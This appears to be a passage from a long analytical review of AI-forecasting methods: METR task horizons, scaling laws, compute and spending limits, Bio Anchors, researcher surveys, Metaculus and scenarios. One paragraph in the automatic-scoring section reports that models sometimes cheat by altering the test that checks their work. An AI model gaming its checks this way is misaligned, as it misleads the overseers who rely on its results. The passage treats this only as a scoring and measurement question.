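Witkin objects most strongly to the measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited the engineers it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 2025 paper used 286 successful attempts on the 97 main software tasks, or about three per task, and many came from the same people. METR also paid by the hour, which rewards slow work, though it offered bonuses for finishing successfully and for being fastest.

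Three people are too few to establish how long any one task takes. Across 97 tasks, chance errors partly cancel, but errors from how the people were chosen do not. METR has conceded that its times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam reports an estimate that a specialist in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster on every task, all horizons would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would be unaffected. Any given horizon would arrive about a year later with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and almost two years later with one of seven months.

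Errors in the recorded human times would make the doubling time wrong only if they changed with task length, which is quite possible. Engineers can pad their hours more easily on a long task than on a 30-second one, which would make the trend look too steep. But METR counted only successful attempts, so if slower engineers tend to give up on long tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the trend looks too shallow. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

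Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the scale is arbitrary. The time it takes to count the words in a passage depends on the passage's length, and the time it takes to answer a question depends on the question. They think one could assemble a set of tasks averaging 30 seconds on which GPT-4 succeeds half the time, and another averaging 20 minutes with the same success rate. They also point out that METR tested only software tasks, for which developers can generate a lot of training data.

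This is a good argument against treating a model's horizon as a general measure of what it can do in an hour. It is a weaker argument against the trend, because METR compares models on one suite, and a different mix of tasks could raise or lower all their horizons together. The long-run doubling time also changed little when METR enlarged the suite in January, though the new version still consisted largely of the same kind of work. METR's 2025 data cannot rule out a different slope for literature reviews or experimental design.

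### Automatic scoring

A program can score only tasks with a clear right answer, and Witkin lists other differences from real work that METR described in its 2025 paper. The tasks involved no other people or agents and rarely required the model to conserve a limited resource. Single mistakes seldom had serious consequences, and the environment changed only when the model changed it. METR rated its longer tasks for such "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts reports that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

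No model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. METR had already noted in the paper that the trend looked much the same on messy and tidy tasks. If so, messiness lowers the horizon without changing how fast it grows. But the comparison only covers tasks with messiness scores up to 8, and METR's whole range for a research paper is higher than that, so it is no evidence about messier work. The November update extends the evidence somewhat by adding tasks that call for judgment, on which models still lag behind people. Naam puts the 80% horizon on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google at minutes instead of hours.

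Leaked answers are another concern. METR acknowledges that about a third of the tasks in the collection it used for its main software tasks have public solutions, though Marcus and Davis stress that most of the problems are unpublished. As with other benchmarks, the effect on the trend depends on whether newer models have gained more from leaks than older ones did.

Models can also cheat, for instance by altering the test that checks their work, and METR then has to decide how to count the attempt. Suppose a model passes the scorer on 60% of its attempts at tasks of a certain length, but cheated in a sixth of those passes. Counting the cheated passes as failures lowers its success rate to 50%. If the log-odds of success fell by the same amount at every task length, the time horizon would halve on a curve as gentle as the one for Claude Opus 4.5. Excluding the cheated attempts would give a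 value in between. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, counting cheats as failures rather than successes makes a difference of 3.6 months of progress, so a forecast stated as a time horizon should specify how cheated attempts are counted.

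## Projecting from computing power, data and money

Trends in scores and task lengths show how fast models have improved but not why. Forecasters who work from inputs argue that models improve because companies train them with more computing power and find better training methods. They therefore estimate how both will grow, and from that how capable models will become. The main advantage of this approach is that it can warn of a turning point. A trend line bends only after progress has slowed, whereas a shortage of electricity or money in 2029 may show up years earlier in construction plans and company accounts.

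### Scaling laws and GPT-4

The conversion starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its training compute:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute, in arithmetic operations. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word and is high when the model gives the correct word a low probability. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is not fully predictable. A sets the size of the rest of the loss, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts that part by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute.

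OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a very accurate prediction of this kind. OpenAI trained small models with the same method as GPT-4 but at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted the formula to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

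OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. For this it used models with at most a thousandth of the compute and a similar formula:

average of −ln(pass rate) = B·C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and B and k are fitted constants. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. Very low pass rates are hard to estimate, and this formula, like log-odds, does not work for a score of zero.

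OpenAI's result covered a thousandfold increase in training compute, which would take a little over four years if compute grows fivefold a year. But it is limited evidence for four-year projections, because OpenAI kept its training method fixed and predicted a model it was already building. A projection to 2030 has to cover methods that nobody has chosen yet.

### From loss to task scores

Loss is an average over a huge number of words, so a small improvement anywhere in the text lowers it slightly. A task score depends on fewer, more specific events. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a 20% probability and one of the wrong answers 25%, so it picks the wrong answer and scores zero. A larger model gives the right answer 30%. It scores a point if the wrong answer's probability has risen to 28%, but zero if it has risen to 35%. The loss on the right answer is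 the same in both cases, so predicting the score also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Scores on tasks with many steps are also hard to project, because steady gains per step can look like a sudden jump in the score. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%.

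In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues hoped that researchers would design new tests whose scores scale predictably. Lourie and colleagues re-examined data and models from two earlier projects in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that most tasks had no predictable scaling law. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) puts the share of tasks that scaled reliably in their work as low as 39%. Some scores fell as models grew, some followed no trend and others jumped. A pattern that held in one experimental set-up could also disappear in another. Lourie and colleagues caution that the two projects may share biases and that better techniques may yet overcome the problem.

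Researchers often try to avoid the problem by predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that supports this approach. Loss corresponded to ability even when the models differed in size and design, as long as the training data stayed the same. This is consistent with Lourie and colleagues, because two models with equal loss can have equal scores even if nobody could have predicted the score. The result is of limited use for a projection to 2029, since companies can change their training data with every new model.

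### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a company reach the same performance with fewer operations, and forecasters count this saving as if it were extra compute. Effective compute grows at the combined rate:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, or about 3,400x in three years. If efficiency grows 6x a year instead, effective compute grows 30x a year, or 27,000x in three years.

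Estimates of efficiency growth differ by more than this. Many are halving times for the compute needed to reach a given result, which the table converts into yearly growth. Cotra's figure comes from her 2020 Bio Anchors forecast, described at the end of this section. The superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on earlier questions, took part in a 2022 tournament that Hadshar (2023) analyses in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

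| Estimate | Halving time | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2x to 1.4x | 2x to 3x |
| Superforecasters, for image classification | 1.6 years | 1.5x | 4x |
| Measured for image classification, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7x | 5x |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 9 months | 2.5x | 16x |
| Epoch AI, later | 7.6 months | 3x | 27x |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites research in which the apparent rate varied tenfold between easy tasks, where most of the savings had already been found, and hard ones. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most compute, an analyst working from past models may also credit compute with gains that came from algorithms.

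This disagreement matters less for projecting capability than the table suggests. Suppose that effective compute grew 15x a year while Epoch's index rose at its recent 14 points a year, and that the index rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase. If growth in training compute then halved to 2.5x a year, the index would rise 10.4 points a year. If efficiency had been growing 6x a year rather than 3x, each tenfold increase would have added fewer points, and the same slowdown would leave 11.1 points a year. Over three years the two assumptions give gains of 31 and 33 points, although their estimates of effective compute differ by a factor of eight. The slowdown itself reduces the three-year gain by about ten points. The reduction could be larger, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

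### Reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning

The scaling law above describes pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text. Companies now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They use still more each time a reasoning model answers a question. Neither use necessarily lowers the loss on ordinary text, so a forecast of that loss can miss much of the improvement in capabilities.

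Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers that GPT-5 probably was not built on a much better pretrained model, and takes this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from extra reinforcement learning than from extra pretraining. This is an outsider's guess, but it would explain how capability could rise quickly without a similar rise in pretraining compute.

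Some of these gains may be hard to repeat. A company can raise reinforcement learning from 1% of its training compute to 50%, a fiftyfold increase, only once. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total training compute. Run-time reasoning is limited by its recurring cost, because the company or its customer pays for it with every answer. A forecast of what a model will be able to do in 2029 should therefore specify how much can be spent on each task.

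Outsiders can't check directly how companies divide their compute. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in 2023, and the figures for the leading closed models of 2026 are not public. Forecasters have to work from chip sales, data centres and company spending, so they can estimate total compute much better than the share that went into any one model.

### Limits on inputs to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024, asked whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year, faster than mobile phone adoption in the 1980s (2x) or human genome sequencing from 2008 to 2015 (3.3x). Epoch examined power, chip production, data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays in the computation. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, about 3,000 times its estimate for GPT-5. Epoch's later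 report for Google DeepMind, *AI in 2030*, lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons growth could slow, and automated AI research as a reason it could speed up. Pauses by the laboratories would also slow growth.

Feasible growth is not the same as likely growth, and the newest figures are mixed.

**Power.** Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that American AI data centres had about 5 gigawatts of capacity, split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. Epoch expects the largest single training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch's April 2025 projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Epoch thought companies would probably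 be able to get the chips and capital for this, but might not be able to get the power.

**Chips and memory.** According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which collects its figures up to November 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, well below 4x or 5x. Each chip also needs fast memory, so a memory shortage would limit supply even if processors were plentiful. Laboratories can outgrow the market for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew 5x a year while supply grew 2.5x, their share would double every year, leaving almost no compute for them to take after about two years.

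**Data.** Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training text. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) notes that, according to the Chinchilla study of that year, the amount of text should grow in proportion to model size. A hundredfold increase in compute then requires ten times as much text, and an increase from GPT-5's training compute to 2 × 10²⁹ operations requires about 55 times as much. Companies can make up for a shortage of text by using more compute on the text they have, or by adding audio and video.

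**Money.** Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Anthropic's spending has grown 4x a year, and OpenAI's has grown 3x. At 4x, Anthropic alone would be spending $640 billion a year by autumn 2028 and $2.6 trillion a year by autumn 2029. Spending can hardly keep growing that fast until 2030. Training runs could still grow faster than budgets for some time, because each run uses only part of the budget. A commenter on *Takeoff speeds update* compares Epoch's estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train with OpenAI's total compute costs of $7 billion in 2024.

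Construction time may also slow the growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but such projects typically take one to two years, and Meta's much larger Hyperion site will take four or five. The slowdown is not obvious yet. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Because construction is slow, many of the data centres that will train the models of 2028 are already being built, and a two-year projection of compute can rely partly on these projects. A four-year projection depends much more on investments that companies have yet to make.

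### The Bio Anchors forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is the Bio Anchors report, which Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She asked when a company could afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She released the report in a post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she called her numerical estimates "very much in flux".

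Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains the method. Cotra first estimated how much compute such a model would need with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six comparisons with biology, called "anchors". Three of them assume a neural network that does as much computation per second as the human brain. They differ in how long the model must act before one can tell whether a change improved it, from about a second to decades. The table combines these three.

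| Anchor | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like neural network, three versions | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not specified | 10% |

Cotra then estimated what companies could afford. She assumed that efficiency would double every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Combining the two distributions gave a 10% chance of enough compute by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. She rounded her own median to 2050, and in 2022 she moved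 it to 2040.

The result depends heavily on the growth assumptions. When Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' median forecasts and kept the anchors unchanged, the median year moved to about 2090.

### Were the growth rates the problem?

Alexander argues that the report's structure held up but that its date was about twenty years too late because Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. He finds that her estimates for spending and the price of compute were close, but that algorithmic efficiency grew about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. On the Epoch figures he uses, compute grew 3.6x a year and efficiency 3x, for a combined 10.7x a year. Cotra based her efficiency estimate mainly on a study of image classification, and she wrote that she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other input. She also assumed slower progress than that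 study had measured, which accounts for almost a third of her error on efficiency.

Simple arithmetic supports much of this diagnosis. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020. Growth of 10.7x a year from that level would reach the middle neural-network anchor, 3 × 10³⁴, in about 2031. Faster growth in inputs is therefore enough to move Cotra's median two decades earlier without changing her anchors. The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same pace, which would require a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁹ operations by 2031, close to the most that Epoch thought feasible for 2030.

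Besides efficiency, Cotra also set the growth of training compute too low. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply that it grows about 1.9x a year, against the 3.6x that Alexander uses. On a log scale, efficiency accounts for a little over half of the gap in effective compute, and training compute accounts for the rest. Alexander's view of the level of spending in 2025 is better supported. Cotra's $1 billion was two and a half times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, whereas the superforecasters expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million.

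A similar model gives a less clear result. *Takeoff speeds update* revises Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Bio Anchors and projected full automation of the economy around 2040. Faster growth in effective compute moved that date to late 2034. The assumption that the AI of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure that is hard to verify, alone moved it to 2032. In that model, AI's starting capability mattered at least as much as how fast the inputs grew.

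The claim that the structure held is harder to test. Growth of 10.7x a year would reach even the evolution anchor by about 2038, so anchors that differ by a factor of ten trillion give dates only 13 years apart. At that rate, almost any anchor would have produced an early date, so a plausible date is little evidence that the anchors are right. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that the anchors were never sound, since over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, and that averaging several estimates doesn't help if the process that produced them is faulty. The essay adds that run-time reasoning changed how capability scales, which Cotra had not foreseen. A commenter replies that run-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it changes less than the essay claims.

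The human-lifetime anchor has probably failed already. Multiplying Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-5 by five years of efficiency growth at 3x a year gives about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations at 2020 efficiency. That exceeds the anchor, yet GPT-5 did not bring about anything like a new Industrial Revolution. Cotra had given this anchor only a 5% weight, and no event has yet tested the others. Alexander judges the 2050 date mainly against what forecasters now expect. Cotra's error on efficiency is easier to establish, and it matters even for short projections. If efficiency grows 3x a year, a projection that assumes 1.3x makes effective compute 12 times too low after three years and 28 times too low after four.

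## Asking experts and forecasters, and writing scenarios

Trend lines and estimates of inputs can't easily account for a new law, a war that cuts off the supply of chips, or a laboratory's decision to stop training. People can weigh such possibilities alongside the trends and inputs. Anthony (2020) asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and the factors they discussed included a Chinese attack on Taiwan, delays in connecting to the power grid, and export controls on memory and advanced chips.

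People can also answer questions for which there is no data series to extrapolate. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts whether AI will rank as the "technology of the decade" or the "technology of the century", according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

### Surveys of published researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. They warn that these experts in AI research may have no particular skill at forecasting. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach, obscures the topic in the invitation and pays participants so that the survey doesn't attract mainly people with strong views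 about AI. In 2023, 15% of those invited took part.

Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's points and then averages the curves. On the 2023 average, the chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The average for 2027 would also have been 10% if one respondent in ten had been certain it would happen by then and everyone else had thought it impossible, so the figure doesn't show what a typical respondent believed.

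Survey results can take a long time to appear. AI Impacts collected answers to its 2024 survey in December of that year but published them only in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. By then, almost half the lead time for a forecast about the end of 2028 had passed. The response rate had also fallen to 10%, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

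Survey forecasts can depend heavily on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic's staff know more about coming models than the public does, but they also chose to work at an AI company and may profit from its success. The survey cannot separate these explanations for the gap.

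### Similar questions, answers decades apart

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others the same question about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, but in all four surveys it was more than fifty years later. The table gives the years in which the average forecast reached 50%.

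| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which states it as 122 years away. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, and the others come from Grace and colleagues.

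Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations comes after several about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and considering those jobs first may make full automation seem harder. Some people may also think of physical work only when they read "occupations", or estimate when employers will adopt the machines, although the question asks them to ignore adoption.

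The gap is smaller in years at the early end of the forecast, but about the same in proportion. In 2023 the average forecast reached a 10% chance in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations, which were 4 and 14 years away. The 50% dates were 24 and 93 years away. In both cases, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the predicted wait three to four times as long.

A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts gives half its respondents a probability and asks for a year, and gives the other half a year and asks for a probability. In 2023 the first group expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while the second group expected the same chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts weights them equally.

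A date from one of these surveys is therefore weak evidence about when something will happen. Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stays nearly the same. From 2022 to 2024, the date for tasks moved 18 years earlier and the date for occupations 66 years earlier.

### Panels, tournaments and open platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to the same panel repeatedly. It can then compare answers from only the people who responded in both of the rounds being compared, so newcomers cannot cause an apparent change of opinion. Tournament organisers also score the answers, which gives forecasters a reason to state what they really believe. In the institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters also exchanged arguments and tried to persuade one another.

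Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking, but forecasters define it differently. The institute therefore asks how likely it is that more than half of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This question is about the panel's future opinion, so forecasters don't need to share a definition to answer it.

A forecast of how many panelists will choose a scenario is easy to misreport as the probability of that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. It then reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of that scenario. But an expert who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, even though she sees no chance that most of them will. Commenters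 on the page for the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe a correction made after the blogger titotal criticized the reporting.

Metaculus lets anyone make forecasts and combines them into a community prediction. It also scores each user over time, which encourages people to update their forecasts, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Scoring works best on questions that resolve soon. By October 2026, 755 forecasters had predicted the highest score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 before 2027, and their accuracy will be clear within weeks of the new year. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is due to close in 2199, so the prospect of a score may do little to make forecasters more careful.

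### Combining forecasts

Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 2%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 17.3% and the median is 10%. Averaging the log-odds of the three forecasts (−3.89, −2.20 and −0.41) gives −2.16, which converts back to a probability of 10.3%. The table also shows what happens when one forecaster becomes more extreme.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Mean in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
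| 2%, 10%, 40% | 17.3% | 10% | 10.3% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34.0% | 10% | 21.5% |
| 8%, 10%, 12% | 10.0% | 10% | 9.9% |

The choice matters mainly when forecasters disagree widely and some give chances close to 0% or 100%, which is common for questions about advanced AI. Lowering one forecast from 2% to 0.1% hardly changes the mean but cuts the log-odds result by more than half. That drop improves the estimate if the forecaster knows something the others don't, but worsens it if she is merely overconfident. The median ignores both extremes, so it protects against one reckless forecaster but also discards what one well-informed forecaster knows. With the original three forecasts, a funder who makes contingency plans for anything above 15% would act on the mean but not on the median or the log-odds result.

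### How the Metaculus dates have moved

Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general" and "general" AI. Each lists several tests that a single system must pass, and the tests for general AI are harder. The Decoder reported that the forecast date for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Copies of Metaculus' pages show that the date then moved later for some time.

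| Date of copy | Median for weakly general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 24 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months |

For a year and a half, the predicted date moved back as fast as time passed. This can happen without any disappointing news. The December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives a 25% chance that the event would happen by 10 September 2025. Once that day had passed without it, a consistent forecaster would have removed that quarter of the probability. Her new median would have been the date by which she had originally given the event a 62.5% chance of happening, somewhere between December 2026 and October 2029. The October 2025 median falls within that range. More generally, a forecaster who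 always gives the event a 29% chance of happening in the coming year will always have a median about two years away.

The forecast date moved earlier between Metaculus' June 2026 copy and its October copy. The passing of time alone can only make the date later, so the change needs another explanation. Oddly, the October forecast also gives a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, a month before the copy was made. Some forecasters may think an existing model would already pass the tests, while others may not have updated their answers.

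The forecast date for general AI has moved less, from April 2030 in a copy from February 2025 to November 2030 in October 2026. Over the same period, the range containing the middle half of the probability narrowed from 11.5 years to 8.5.

A community prediction can also change because different people take part. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tries to avoid this by following individuals who made at least two forecasts. Most of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, but everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Metaculus' date for weakly general AI, however, was still later in June 2026 than in October 2025. The comparison is rough, because the individuals used different definitions of AGI and the chart includes guesses at some of their ranges.

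### What a scenario can be scored on

A scenario describes one possible future in detail. The best-known example is *AI 2027* by the AI Futures Project, which calls itself "highly uncertain" and hopes the story will "rhyme with reality". According to Manuel, in *AI 2027*, the project drew on trends, expert feedback and wargames, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments. The main advantage of a scenario is that its author has to make the parts fit together, whereas a survey respondent can name a year for AGI without considering whether a government would intervene first.

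The detail that makes a scenario useful also makes it unlikely to come true as a whole. If a scenario makes 20 claims, and each has an 80% chance of being right given that all the earlier ones are, the chance that all 20 are right is about 1%. Readers should not reject the scenario because one detail fails, or treat a run of plausible details as evidence that the whole story is likely. Scoring each claim separately is better, but it requires the author to state probabilities and dates. Without them, readers can count the correct claims but cannot tell whether the author predicted something surprising or something almost everyone expected.

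A scenario can be set in the year its author considers most likely for an event, even though she expects the event to happen later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 14% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen in 2027. AI Futures Project says that its own distribution is skewed in this way, with a long tail of later dates. A scenario should therefore come with the author's full distribution, and one should score that distribution rather than the scenario's date.

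Forecasters can also write several scenarios and ask a panel how likely each one is. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study in which economists gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, with semi-autonomous research laboratories, and 14% to "rapid" progress, with years of research done in days. A funder can then plan for both scenarios and weight each accordingly.

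Agreement between scenarios and trend lines is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2026, two authors at AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because METR had published a faster trend, so their judgment is not independent of METR's chart.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, but the best human forecasters still seem to do better. In four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, Metaculus compared its professional forecasters with a team of the best automated ones, and the professionals scored higher each time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 the best model was close to the Metaculus community prediction but still far below the professionals. The strongest models of autumn 2026 were released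 after that comparison, so the gap may have narrowed.

Claims that models already forecast as well as people often rest on backtests, which use questions whose outcomes are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why backtests are hard to trust. A model may have seen the outcome in its training data, and a search restricted to old pages can return text that someone edited later. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a researcher in 2025 uses only settled questions, the answer to "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" must be no, because a yes could not have been settled until 2026. Models may also copy human forecasts they find online, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that a model could replace the people it copied.

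A weakness that matters more for projecting AI progress is that more capable models can make worse forecasts when growth speeds up and then stops. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible future values instead of a yes-or-no probability. They used series that grow ever faster and may then break, including epidemics, house prices and inflation. At longer lead times, models with higher ECI scores tended to do worse. The correlation between ECI score and accuracy was −0.62 in simulated epidemics, but +0.61 in series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. The more capable models recognised the exponential growth and raised the top of their range to follow it, so they were further off when the growth stopped. This problem did not show up when the same forecasts were scored as yes-or-no predictions.

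METR's time horizon also grows exponentially and might slow down. Merrill and colleagues did not test models on it, and cautious projections of it have mostly been too low so far. A model that followed the growth would have done better than those projections, and would continue to do so until the growth slowed.

There is little good evidence on how well language models forecast AI progress, partly because a model is obsolete before anyone can score its three-year forecasts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the AI Impacts question about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Their answer matches the median that Portfolio reports for researchers in the 2024 survey. But there is no outcome to score either group against, and the models may have learned their answer from earlier discussions of the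 question.

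## How forecasts made between 2016 and 2022 turned out

Forecasts made between 2016 and 2022 are old enough to score, some at lead times of three years or more. All the forecasts below predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they show how well people foresaw that jump in capabilities.

### Test scores on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. The two best known are MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The best models at the time scored 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU, where random guessing gives about 25%.

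Cotra reviewed the results in 2023 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The forecasters expected the best models to score about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU by June 2022, but the actual scores were 50% and 68%. They had considered anything above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. In log-odds, they expected the MATH score to rise by 0.7 in under a year, and it rose by 2.6.

The size of that miss depended partly on luck. Google published the 50% result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was 7%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). If Google had published the result a day later, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

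Hypermind's software also limited how wide an interval a forecaster could enter. One participant commented under Steinhardt's post that this had "massively constrained some predictions". The limit helps explain why the result fell so far outside the forecasters' ranges, but not why their median was so low. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, had no such limit when it forecast the MATH score for 2026, and still gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50%.

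Forecasters in 2021 also had hardly any trend to extend. The researchers who created MATH found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and they thought substantial progress would need better algorithms. They may well have been right about the algorithms, but neither they nor the forecasters expected the improvement to come so soon.

Forecasts for the following year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for 30 June 2023. The best MATH score on that date was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly more progress than occurred. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Steinhardt thinks the Metaculus community did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had a month more information than either, yet the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

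Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had correctly expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from scaling up models. For MATH, he had listed several of the improvements that mattered but forgot that the new, larger models would also train on more data.

People inside the companies already knew some of the results that surprised forecasters. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament described below skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. An outsider forecasting one year ahead may be guessing a result that someone already has.

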